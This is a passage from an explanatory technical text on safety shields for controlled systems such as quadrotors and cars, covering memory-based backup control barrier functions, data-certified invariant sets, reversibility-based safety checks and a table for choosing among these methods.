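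With continuous positions and speeds, however, a later recovery will almost never end in exactly the same state. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) therefore stores balls of states along a simulated recovery. The backup policy must take every state in a ball into the next ball, and the last ball must lie inside the original terminal set or a ball stored earlier.

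The system must also stay inside the stored region on the way from one ball to the next. For two successive balls with radii R and R′, a sufficient condition is

R′² ≥ (1 + 2μϑ)R² + ‖d‖² + 2RE.

Here ϑ is the travel time between the balls, d is the vector between their centres, and μ bounds the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. E is the error from assuming the centre moves in a straight line at its initial velocity. With R = 1, μ = 0.1, ϑ = 0.1, ‖d‖ = 0.2 and E = 0.01, the next ball needs a radius of at least 1.04. Balls further from the terminal set usually have to be smaller, so a long recovery may need many balls.

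Uzun and Daş prove that the union of the balls and the original terminal set is invariant under the backup policy, and that adding balls that meet the conditions preserves safety. To decide where to add them, the program predicts the task controller's path and searches for recoveries that end just short of the terminal set. A wrong prediction wastes computing time but does not make the shield unsafe.

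In a simulated test of the method, a quadrotor with six state variables had to descend 11 metres through a narrow slot. With a 5-second horizon, the standard filter stopped it at a height of 8.64 metres. With memory and the same horizon, three successive additions lowered this limit to 5.33 metres, then 2.36 metres, then below the goal. The standard filter also let the quadrotor reach the goal when given a 10-second horizon.

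Storing balls therefore saves computation, but it saved little here. The shorter simulation saved about 1.3 milliseconds per decision, while searching through 6,229 stored balls took up to 0.5 milliseconds. The quadrotor also had to wait each time the program added a ball. Storing balls should help more when simulation is slow, but each ball is valid only for the model, obstacles and backup policy that the program used to certify it. If an obstacle moves, the shield has to discard every ball that the change could affect.

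### Growing the set from data

Without a model to simulate, a program has to infer from recorded transitions which states are safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) looks for a set in which some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It assumes that the transition probabilities are an unknown linear combination of known features of the state and action. Regression gives a cautious lower bound on the probability of staying in a given set, and the program repeatedly removes states whose bound is too low until the set stops changing.

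The data used to select the set of recoverable states cannot also be used to certify it. Suppose 100 states each carry a 5% risk of failure, and the program tries each one 20 times. About 36 of them will not fail in any trial. If the program keeps only those states, the set will have no failures in the data, although every state in it is as risky as the ones removed.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent batch of data and use it only to test the finished set. If the set passes, it is valid with the chosen confidence. Each later enlargement also needs fresh data and adds another risk of error. With 20 enlargements at 95% confidence each, the chance of accepting at least one invalid set could be as high as 64%.

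In 30 simulated runs of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the shield raised the number of fully safe runs from 9 to 30 for each of two learning methods, DQN and SARSA. With the shield, DQN reached the goal in 28 runs instead of 23, but SARSA reached it in 20 instead of 23. The theorem does not cover this test because it requires the probability of landing in any region to change gradually with the state. MountainCar has no randomness, so that probability jumps from 0 to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned the width of the confidence bounds by hand.

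#### Moves that the machine can undo

A designer may have a good simulator but be unable to write down the safety constraint, for example because it is unclear which combinations of speed and terrain will damage a robot. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, assume only that failure is permanent, so a new state cannot be a failure if the robot can get from it back to a state known to be safe. Their program, SAVMPC, searches for such a return path before each move. A chain of these paths leads back to the starting state.

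The test is stricter than necessary for moves that are harmless but irreversible. A car without a reverse gear could never pass it by driving forwards. It can also be too lenient, because the program accepts a return that ends within a small tolerance of the previous state, and the condition as written allows a return of zero steps. A robot that moves less than the tolerance at each step would therefore pass automatically, and could creep into a hole without the program ever finding a way back.

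In tests covering 300,000 random runs of up to ten steps each, SAVMPC never accepted an unsafe state. It wrongly rejected 264,064 moves with the tighter of two tolerances and 27,974 with the looser one. It also allowed no violations during training on a cart-pole task and a navigation task. On the cart-pole task, its average reward was 534, compared with 538 for a shield that knew the true constraint. On the navigation task, the averages were 843 and 782, but results varied widely between runs. When SAVMPC found no acceptable action, it ended the run and reset the simulation, which is rarely possible with a real machine in motion.

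### Choosing a method

If the computer has time to spare, the designer should first try a longer horizon, which needs no new proof. After that, the choice depends mainly on the number of state variables, the model and the time available before deployment. All the results in this section come from simulations, so the sizes in the table are only a rough guide.

| State variables | Model | Time offline | Method to try first |
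|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4 | Accurate and close to polynomial | Some | Sum-of-squares synthesis |
| 5 or more | Accurate | Little | A second manoeuvre or a faster recovery controller; memory if long simulations are too slow |
| 5 or more | Accurate | Enough for training | A trained policy alongside the designed ones |
| 2 or 3 | Known, with bounded disturbances | Enough for training | A trained recovery policy with a worst-case check |
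| 2 or 3 | Unknown | Enough to collect separate data for growing and testing | Data-certified growth |
| Up to about 5 | Accurate simulator, but no written constraint | Little | Reversibility, if failure is permanent and resets are possible |

Whichever method the designer chooses, it is a mistake to add states merely because a run passed through them safely. The car might be 31 metres from the wall at 12 m/s and survive because the learned policy happened to steer into the escape lane. That does not make the state recoverable for a shield whose only backup policy is braking. Even a successful run of the backup policy shows only that the exact state where it began is recoverable. The car can stop from 9 metres at 6 m/s, but a program that rounds distances to the nearest metre will treat 8.6 metres as equally safe, and from there the car hits the wall.

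One such mistake can affect many decisions, because the shield will allow every action whose recovery ends in the faulty state. A program that adds states should therefore store each region with its proof and the policy and model the proof applies to, and reject any region without a proof.
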